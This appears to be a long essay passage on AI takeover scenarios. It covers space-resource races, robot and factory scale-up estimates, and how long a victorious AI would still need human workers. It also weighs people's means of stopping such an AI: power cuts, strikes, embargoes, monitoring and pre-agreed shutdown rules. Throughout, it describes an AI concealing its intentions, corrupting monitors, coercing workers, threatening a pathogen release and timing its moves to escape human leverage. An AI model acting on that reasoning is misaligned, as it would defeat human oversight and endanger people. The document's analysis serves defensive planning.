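A first claim to resources in space might only preserve an existing lead. Suppose a country has grown to 90 percent of world output because its technology is better. Once it runs out of things to invent, other countries will eventually copy its technology and catch up. But if each country has by then claimed a share of the solar system in proportion to its output, the leader keeps 90 percent of the resources even after the others' technology catches up. *How to make the future better* makes a similar argument and adds that a single company might turn a temporary technological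 advantage into permanent material superiority this way.

Being the first to claim resources in space would matter much more if a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all of them. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Other countries would see what was at stake and might try to stop it, though the leading country might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty on Earth.

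The size of a lead in space depends largely on how fast machines there can copy themselves. Suppose a country lands a million tonnes of self-copying machinery on Mercury, and a rival lands the same amount six months later. Turning most of the planet into machines takes about 47 doublings. If each doubling takes a month, this takes about four years, and the first country ends up with 64 times as much machinery as its rival, or 98 percent of the total. If each takes a year, it takes nearly half a century, and the first country ends up with only 59 percent. Both colonies grow exponentially at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays the same after the second lands, and it becomes permanent when the planet runs out of material. The calculation ignores waste heat, which might slow both colonies considerably.

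Space could also favour whoever gets there first for other reasons. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discussed the shortage of good orbits, the extra practice an early arrival gets, and the advantage of building with material already in space. They also considered whether a country with a big lead in rockets could "pull up the ladder" and keep its rivals out of space.

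The United States already has such a lead. According to the podcast *SpaceX and the economics of space* (Pethokoukis, 2026), SpaceX launched more than 80 percent of all the mass that reached orbit in 2025, and the American share of launch capacity could rise to around 99 percent once the company's much larger Starship rocket is in service. But other governments are unlikely to leave the business to SpaceX. The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* reports that they often insist on launching national satellites on national rockets. It lists more than 30 projects for small launchers over the past decade, though only a few have reached orbit.

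Space may also matter less than it seems if somebody wins on Earth first. One comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that Earth has so much room left to grow that superexponential growth would settle the contest before anyone needed to leave. The first steps into space are modest. Several companies have announced plans for AI data centres in orbit, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains that the main reason is the stronger and steadier sunlight solar panels get there.

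The law gives a first claimant only partial support. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body, but a 2015 American law lets American citizens and companies own what they extract there. In practice, a claimant could keep only what it could defend. Parrack and Davidson discussed how rivals might fight back by jamming or hacking spacecraft, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. An attack on launch sites would badly hurt a colony that still needs chips and spare parts from Earth, but would have little effect on one that could make its own.

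## How long factories and robots take to carry out a victory

An AI that has beaten people in a contest still depends on people to make its chips and repair the power stations that supply its electricity. It can keep those people working by deceiving, paying or threatening them, or it can replace them with machines. How long it takes to carry out its victory depends largely on how soon it has enough of those machines.

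### The robots that exist now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They count far more simpler machines: 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. They don't put much trust in the doubling time, because growth started from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

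Production has kept growing fast. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites the market research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites another firm's estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter. Nobody has an exact count, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

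Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports IDC's estimate that about 70 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Around 30 percent, or roughly 7,500 robots, went into real work, up from 16 percent, or about 3,000, in all of 2025. The working robots do narrow jobs. One model, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre.

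IDC now expects manufacturers to ship more than 750,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030, up from 510,000 in its April report, *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Either number would be far too few robots to give an AI a workforce.

### Factories, gears and wartime precedents

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as the world could make. In their main example this happens at the end of 2027.

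Manufacturers would first need factories. Building one in China usually takes ten to twelve months, or six to nine at best. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries a comparable project takes two years or more. Manufacturers would therefore spend much of 2028 building capacity. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The workforce would be fairly small, with some 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

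The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid contains 20 to 40. Load-bearing joints suit one type, the planetary reducer, and manufacturers make about three million of those a year. The robot in the study uses six planetary reducers, so even if every one went into a humanoid, manufacturers could build only 500,000 robots a year. Hands with many finely controlled joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But a reducer is much easier to make than a chip and needs no clean room, so Denain and Rivière think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold after a surge in demand.

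They also looked at how fast production grew in earlier emergencies. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. For Soviet tanks, the figures were 1.32 and 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding. Production of small attack drones in the Ukraine war got going faster because people could assemble them in workshops.

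The wartime record suggests that humanoid production could reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's estimates are lower once they account for factories and reducers. They call 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

These are yearly production rates, and the total number of robots lags behind them. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would have made about six million robots by then. If that growth continued, the total would pass 20 million roughly a year later.

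*AI 2027* assumes a much faster build-up, reaching a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which is above Denain and Rivière's plausible range for two years later. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the whole effort, and they leave out robots that help build more robots, so a capable AI in charge might go faster. But they also assume that the robots are already good enough and that money is no obstacle.

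### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, continues from where the Epoch AI study stops. It divides the process of machines making more machines into three stages.

In the first stage, people do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI watches them, corrects them and reorganises the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers could become twice as productive, that better management could triple output, and that office workers who move to manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by twelve, or about ten when rounded down.

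Tenfold looks too high, because even someone with perfect instructions has to wait for the furnace or the lathe, and building more of them takes time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses data on output per unit of all inputs, including machines. He notes that a factory near the top of its industry produces about 50 percent more than the average one from the same inputs, and that better management, research, computing and training could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad factories. Whatever the right figure, the AI depends heavily on people at this stage, because it has taken over their planning but still needs them to do the physical work.

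In the second stage, robots replace human manual labor. The factories together must be able to make every machine they contain, but no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half of its own buildings and equipment. It could therefore copy itself in two years, and good AI management might cut this to one or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice the normal pace. It does work worth $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories would lengthen that to between one and two years, and free AI planning would shorten it again to about one. Both calculations are rough, and the appendix gives a likely final figure of "a few years", compared with the six years that the world's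 stock of robots most recently took to double.

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, which would speed up the next doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the initial doubling time is one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. Starting from the 60,000 or so humanoids shipped between January 2025 and September 2026, that would make about 30 million, if those robots could do the work.

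The third stage uses much smaller machines, which are generally quicker to build. Smaller organisms also reproduce faster. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar take this as a sign that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, though nobody has designed a rat-sized machine that could rebuild an economy.

### Why the first doubling is the slow one

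Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from much better data. The American government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machining that an aluminium smelter buys. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they put their whole output into expansion.

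Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work, using the production methods of 2017. The maximum growth rate is then about 0.56 a year at normal working hours, which doubles output in roughly 15 months, or 0.79 if plants run around the clock, which doubles it in about ten and a half months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and because, as Davidson argues, it cannot build more workers. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people they replaced could move to the remaining one, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

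The first doubling takes much longer than later ones, because too little of today's economy makes factories and machines. Suppose an economy has 100 factories, of which ten build factories and 90 make consumer goods. If each factory-building plant builds one more like itself every year, the total rises to 110 after one year, then to 130, 170, 250 and 410 over the next four. The first doubling takes about three and a half years, the second a year and a half, and the third little more than a year.

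Binder's full model gives similar results. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* he uses energy production to represent the economy, since every industry needs energy and its production is slow to expand. Without changes in working hours, energy output doubles in about four years and doubles again in about two more. Running everything around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction times return it to about four. The number of robots passes 20 million at about the same time.

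The model assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry, and it starts only when machines can do every job. Power stations, data centres and chip plants could cause further delays. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, and Binder replied that he doubted it but hadn't looked into it in detail.

Binder says that in a contest between states, a two-year head start is worth four times the production. That is true if both economies double every year. In the example with 100 factories, the leader has only 30 percent more factories than its rival when the rival starts and 2.4 times as many three years later, and the ratio approaches four only after that. But the leader has 40 plants that build machinery to the rival's ten as soon as the rival starts, and these plants are also the most useful for making weapons.

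### How long an AI would still need people

An AI that intends to get rid of people cannot rely on them to supplement its robots, as a country can rely on its citizens. In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose self-sufficient AI as a milestone. AIs would reach it if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died, which would require them even to mine quartz and turn it into chips.

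Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance of that happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. They debate the reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

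Lee and Cotra disagree first about whether today's humanoids are held back more by their bodies or their brains. Lee points to the human hand, which has a dense sense of touch and can pick something up without crushing it. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of cloth, where a robot distorts the fabric if it presses too hard and loses its grip if it presses too lightly. Cotra thinks brains are the bigger problem, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a September 2026 result that supports her, because better training accounted for most of the robots' success. Robots from the company Figure completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 homes they had never seen, but only 9 percent when their AI had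 been trained without a set of data on human behaviour. Even with that data, they failed almost half the time at jobs such as folding towels.

Repair may matter more than hands. Lee worries that a robot will work for a week and then have to go back to the factory because an elbow motor has worn out. The number of robots an industry can keep running is its yearly output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. At 7.5 million a year, factories could sustain 37 million robots that last five years, but only 7.5 million that last one year, and fewer than 150,000 that last a week. Repairs would improve those numbers if other robots could do them cheaply. The production forecasts are therefore of little use for judging self-sufficiency until somebody knows how long a humanoid lasts under heavy use.

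Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough to run semiconductor plants. If everyone in the industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a very intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. An AI that had won quietly could also keep the experts employed and learn from them. This would take time too, but it would give the AI a strong reason not to harm them.

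Cotra and Lee disagree most about how many people AIs would still need. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions, but she can imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people to handle the awkward jobs. Lee thinks those jobs are too scattered for that. One person has to be at the mine in Chile, and another has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable. He expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person beside them does the rest, and he isn't sure whether that would take millions of people or hundreds of millions.

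The number of people an AI needs matters because, as Cotra points out, it might find a few thousand volunteers or coerce that many people. Recruiting or coercing tens of millions would be much harder, and they might also refuse to work.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen very fast, but most of the robots have gone to places where nobody depends on them. The number in real work is a better test, and 7,500 in half a year is still too few to settle whether Lee was wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

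Winning also requires less than self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. The takeover would then be complete once people could no longer resist, and robots could replace their labor later.

### The estimates side by side

The estimates start from different points, so the years in them cannot simply be compared.

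| Source | What it measures | Starting point | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasgoo | IDC's forecast of yearly humanoid shipments | Today's market | Over 750,000 by 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly humanoid output three years after a surge in demand | Robots can do most manual work at the end of 2027 | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Forethought | Time for the number of robots to double | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | About a year |
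| Binder | Time for physical output to double | Full automation, with industry already arranged for growth | About a year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | Time for energy output to double | Full automation, with today's mix of industries | About four years, then two more |
| Planned Obsolescence | Delay before the AI industry widely uses AI that could run its whole supply chain | The AI is capable enough | A couple of years at most |
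| Cotra and Lee (Lee's view) | Time to make 100 million to a billion robots | A prototype with all the necessary human abilities | 10–20 years |
| Cotra and Lee | Time until AI is self-sufficient | 2026 | Cotra: more likely than not within 10 years. Lee: median of 50 |

Lee's 50 years and Cotra's ten include the time needed to invent good robots, and some of that time may pass before any contest is decided. Her couple of years and his 10 to 20 are better estimates of the time from decision to execution, because both begin when the technology works. Cotra's figure is low because she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by then. The growth models fall between these two estimates. If robots could already do the work when the contest was decided, an AI might have some 20 million of them after about four years. Otherwise, execution would also include the time needed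 to develop them.

### What could shorten the interval

Using existing car plants would save some construction time. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American plant can switch products in six to ten months, compared with two years or more for a new building. Tesla tried to switch faster in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) describes a plan to stop making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in early May and start building the Optimus robot there in late July or August. Production began in the last quarter of the year, according to Sellers, and Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week. All of Optimus's 10,000 unique parts go through a new production line, and converting an existing building does little to speed up that part of the work.

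For the economy as a whole, conversion helps even less. Binder's model included the option of taking apart existing buildings and machines and reusing the pieces, which saved a few months at most. Most of the surplus is in things like housing, which can't be used to make steel, and much of the rest produces goods people still need.

Better engineering could speed up growth further. In the third part of his series, Binder redesigned production for a world without human workers. Mines and factories would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Machines could be cheap and short-lived, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when output doubles every year. Some methods from 1947 would become attractive again because they used more labour and less equipment. Altogether, he estimates that output could double every four to eight months, even without new inventions.

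Construction delays limit how much such improvements can achieve. Let *a* be the rate at which an economy would grow if every new machine could start work at once, and *T* the delay in years before it does. The actual growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT)

An AI can plan a building in minutes, but construction still takes time because concrete has to harden. With a six-month delay and *a* equal to 1, output doubles in about 12 months instead of eight. If engineers then make the machines twice as productive, raising *a* to 2, the doubling time falls only to about seven months, compared with four without the delay.

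The winning AI could save more time if construction began before the contest was decided. Companies may build robot factories for ordinary commercial reasons long before then, much as American shipyards had orders for aircraft carriers before Pearl Harbor. If a hundred million capable robots are already at work when the contest is decided, the winner may have very little left to build. An AI that is able to wait therefore has a reason to let its customers pay for the factories first.

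Biological or molecular machines might avoid most of this construction. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. If they never ran short of energy or raw material, one gram of these machines would grow to a million tonnes in 40 doublings. That would take less than six weeks at one doubling a day, or more than four and a half years at the rate rats multiply. With daily doubling, inventing the machines would take nearly all the time. Lee grants that a sufficiently smart AI could probably invent them, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody has a good way to estimate how long it would take, because no existing industry works this way.

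An AI might also use a weapon that needs hardly any industry, such as a pathogen. It could hurt people long before the robots were ready, but until then the AI would still need people to run its power stations. The Sociable, summarising a RAND study of extinction risks, lists a way to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need. Cotra similarly argues that AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. Even an attack that left many survivors could kill the few people who knew how to keep a chip plant running.

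An AI's dependence on human workers protects people only if the AI wants to go on existing and judges its own needs correctly. An AI that overestimated its robots might attack too early, and everyone would lose. Shulman described an AI threatening to release a pathogen if people act against it. While the AI still depended on human workers, it could not carry out that threat in full without destroying the workforce it relied on.

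## What people can still stop, and what they need in order to stop it

As long as an AI relies on people for labor, electricity and parts, people could stop it by withholding them. They have five main ways to do this, and some work much faster than others.

| Means | Who controls it | How fast it works | What it costs | How an AI or a rival could blunt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Grid operators, power companies, staff on site | Minutes for the grid supply, a day or more if backup generators have fuel | Little for one site; lives if hospitals and water pumps lose power too | Private power plants, copies at many sites, control of the grid's software |
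| Closing or seizing data centres | Owners, courts, police, soldiers | Hours for one known site, weeks or longer for sites in many countries | Every service that runs there | Hidden copies, lawsuits, a host country that won't help |
| Refusing work | Workers, unions, managers | Days, once enough people join | Wages, shortages, perhaps violence | High pay, threats, lies about the purpose of the work, robots |
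| Withholding parts | Makers of chips, gears and machine tools, and their governments | Weeks to years, depending on stocks | Lost sales, retaliation | Stockpiles, smuggling, other suppliers |
| Denying territory | Landowners, planning authorities, governments | At once for new sites, only by force where robots already hold the ground | Lost investment and jobs | Another country that wants the factories |

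If copies of an AI run in a hundred data centres, cutting the power works only if operators disconnect nearly all of them at about the same time, because any copy that keeps running could restore the rest. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on where it runs. Running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so there are many more places to search.

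Switching an AI off also causes more disruption as people come to rely on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that safeguards are not keeping up.

The effect of an embargo on new robots and spare parts depends on how long robots last. It would remove about a fifth of them in the first year if they last five years, and nearly all of them if they last one year. The fragile elbow motors that worry Lee would therefore make an embargo much more effective.

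If the AI has spread to places that people can't find, the remaining options are much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them and fire back.

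Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably still leave parts of the network working. Specialised AI programs that hunt down a rogue AI are speculative, and people might lose control of those too. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks are probably essential to any overall strategy. Local measures are much less disruptive than his three global options, but they work only while people know where the AI is.

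### Three delays and a deadline

People who hold these means have leverage only if they can use them before the AI stops needing people. Counting from the day the AI gains the upper hand, this requires that

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < time until the winner no longer needs people

Suppose the AI needs 36 months to build enough robots and factories to replace its human workers. People notice what is happening after 12 months, take nine months to agree on a response and need three months to carry it out. They finish in month 24, a year before the AI can do without human workers. If the AI conceals its intentions until month 30, the same response finishes in month 42, six months too late.

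| Case | Notice | Agree | Act | Finished in month | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early discovery | 12 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 36 | 12 months to spare |
| Concealment until month 30 | 30 | 9 | 3 | 42 | 36 | 6 months late |
| Same concealment, response agreed in advance | 30 | 1 | 3 | 34 | 36 | 2 months to spare |
| Same concealment, slower factories | 30 | 9 | 3 | 42 | 48 | 6 months to spare |
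| Slower factories, concealment until month 42 | 42 | 9 | 3 | 54 | 48 | 6 months late |

Slower factories rescue people who find out in month 30 anyway. They don't help if the AI can simply hide for another year.

Nobody knows when discovery will come. With a 36-month deadline and 12 months for agreeing and acting, people have to notice by month 24. If they have a 1 percent chance of noticing each month, they have a 21 percent chance of noticing in time. If building the factories took another year, pushing back the deadline, that chance would rise to 30 percent. Without the extra year, better monitoring that raised the monthly chance to 5 percent would bring it to 71 percent.

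People can also save time by acting before they have agreed on everything. Arbitrum's council froze the stolen ether long before anyone had settled who should get it. A government could halt work on new robot factories while it argued about what to do with the AI, and each month of the halt might postpone the deadline by about a month.

A law could also postpone the deadline. One reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed banning robots skilful enough to maintain computers and other robots, so that AI would still need people. Another thought that requiring a human operator on site would be enough. The first replied that it is easier to see whether a robot has human-level dexterity than whether it has a wireless connection to the internet. The ban would have to hold worldwide, and the first reader admitted that the economic cost would be huge.

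### Noticing

Lee doubts that an AI could build an army without anyone noticing. In replies to readers of Understanding AI, he imagined one with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, it would have to build ports and airports first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. It could split the work among many small, secret workshops, but Lee thought these could make only small arms and that a global war would also require heavy equipment.

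This is a good argument against a secret army, but the factories in *AI 2027* are not secret. Both governments want them and remove the permit obstacles themselves. The AI conceals only what it intends to do with them. One of Lee's readers gave a smaller example. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pack whatever the computer tells them to, so an AI that had taken over the computer could ship goods anywhere without their knowing. An inspector can't learn whose orders robots will follow by counting them at the factory gate.

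Somebody therefore has to examine the AI itself. In late 2026, two leading companies began letting outsiders work inside their organizations. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

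Evaluators who are already inside a company when something goes wrong can start asking questions that day. METR's investigators came to OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. Embedded evaluators may also notice a problem during training, before the AI has gained any advantage. But they depend partly on the company's computers for their evidence, and in Shulman's scenario an AI controls those computers. They can warn people but can't order a shutdown. Even a short delay in publishing their findings adds to the time governments need to agree.

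### Agreeing

RAND has studied how officials might make decisions in an AI emergency through its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which ten to sixteen participants play the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

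The game's scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, and that the agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, but they did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

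Players also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but didn't know which those were, or whether the government could do it. They thought its ability to do so was poor. It would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including foreign ones, and perhaps switches built into the machines. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to organise all this. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

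These exercises are limited evidence about real decisions. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players also learned who the attacker was after a week as part of the scenario, but identifying a real attacker could take longer. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, even though nobody was trying to start a war between nuclear powers. An AI trying to delay a response could plant evidence against a rival state.

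Another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots, shows what happens when officials think they have little time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company believed it had already reached it and wanted government support. Players who thought that whoever got there first would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures take time partly because they give people a chance to catch mistakes. A government that cuts nine months of discussion to a few days may meet the deadline but act against the wrong opponent.

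Preparation can save time without that risk, but few people have a reason to pay for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how to coordinate once prevention has failed. Whoever invests in coordination bears the cost of something that benefits everyone. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where institutions make commitments in advance, share procedures and have permanent places to meet. The players in Robot Insurgency similarly asked for a shutdown plan and a private channel to China to be in place before a crisis. RAND has since helped run exercises on AI-enabled cyber attacks with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI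 safety and cyber misuse*).

### Whether people would refuse to work

Workers can act without waiting for governments. Lee expects that an AI could in theory run a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as it tells them, at least a decade before robots can do everything. He told Cotra he doesn't think people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't.

People have defeated a takeover before by refusing to cooperate. On 13 March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. The elected ministers fled. Trade unions called a general strike, which stopped the trains and cut off electricity and water in much of the city. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the capital.

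The strikers could easily meet the timing condition because everyone had seen the soldiers march in, the unions already existed, and Kapp had nobody to replace the railwaymen. People would have much less reason to strike against an AI that gives good advice and pays good wages. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a version of Lee's society that people might enter willingly, with superintelligent AI coaching unskilled builders by phone. She adds that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Workers who refused might therefore be accused of helping a rival country.

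People's ability to refuse also shrinks as robots take over their work. *Liberty by Design* observes that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse to take part, and predicts that automation will remove this safeguard. An AI doesn't have to replace every worker to escape it. It has the most reason to start with the workers most able to stop it, such as those in power stations and chip plants. If it automates those first, a strike everywhere else would hurt people more than the AI.

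### Whether an AI that has to hide has really won

An AI that could beat people openly seems to have no reason to hide until its robots are ready. If it does hide, people could presumably still beat it, so the contest is not yet decided in the strict sense. On this view, *AI 2027* puts the decision point too early, because Agent-5 spends years avoiding a fight it might lose.

How much people can infer about their chances from an AI's caution depends on what the AI risks by waiting. Suppose discovery means defeat, and staying hidden for 30 months means victory. If the risk of discovery is 1 percent each month, waiting gives the AI a 74 percent chance of winning. If it judges the odds correctly and still waits, its chance of winning an open fight now must be below 74 percent, so people have at least a 26 percent chance of defeating it. But if the risk over the whole period is only one in a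 thousand, even an AI with a 99 percent chance of winning immediately does better to wait. Lifland was describing an AI that considers the risk extremely low, so its caution shows that people have some chance, but that chance might be tiny.

A more basic difficulty is that people can't use leverage they don't know they have. Kasparov had a drawing move in 1984 and lost because he didn't see it. People who could switch off an AI but see no reason to are in much the same position, and an opponent may be working to keep them from seeing one.

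Whether the contest is already decided then depends on whether people can still find out what the AI is doing. If a monitor on a separate network could expose the AI next month, people still have a real chance of winning. If the AI has corrupted every monitor and every adviser, people can no longer win by controlling the power stations, because they would never know they had a reason to use that control. In that case, the contest can be decided years before the robots arrive, even though the AI would lose an open fight.

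However, if people set up a rule beforehand, they can use their leverage without first suspecting that anything is wrong. A robot factory's licence could expire every six months unless inspectors from outside the company renewed it, or data centres could shut down on a fixed schedule while engineers reinstalled their software from offline copies. A factory that closed for one week in 26 would lose about 4 percent of its output. The rule would work only if the AI didn't control the inspectors or the copies, and officials didn't let it talk them out of the rule. An AI as persuasive as Agent-5 would probably try, perhaps by pointing out that a rival country's factories never close.

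### Defenders with AI of their own

People might also have capable AI on their side. Buterin, Ethereum's creator, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

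Buterin applied this to the scenario's biological attack. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would stop spreading. Buterin thought defenses that fell short of a clean victory might still deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, if they made at least partial failure highly likely.

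Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities outside the leading AI's control must run enough of the world's physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thought software would eventually favour defenders. To protect people against persuasion, he wanted them to have a local AI, loyal to them, that checks what other AIs tell them. Politicians, civil servants and programmers would need it most urgently.

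Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asked who would build the defences. He imagined that by 2028 the leading companies would have bought, absorbed or crushed their competitors. The only AIs able to design good defences would then be misaligned, and they would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. He agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could block a particular attack, such as a pathogen, but feared that a six-month lag would be too long. He added that France would have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China as well as protect its power grid from hackers.

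Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to evaluate an AI's alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned AI with human-level ability. The AIs would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test. He expected a superintelligence to succeed, but thought that having to do this might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than people.

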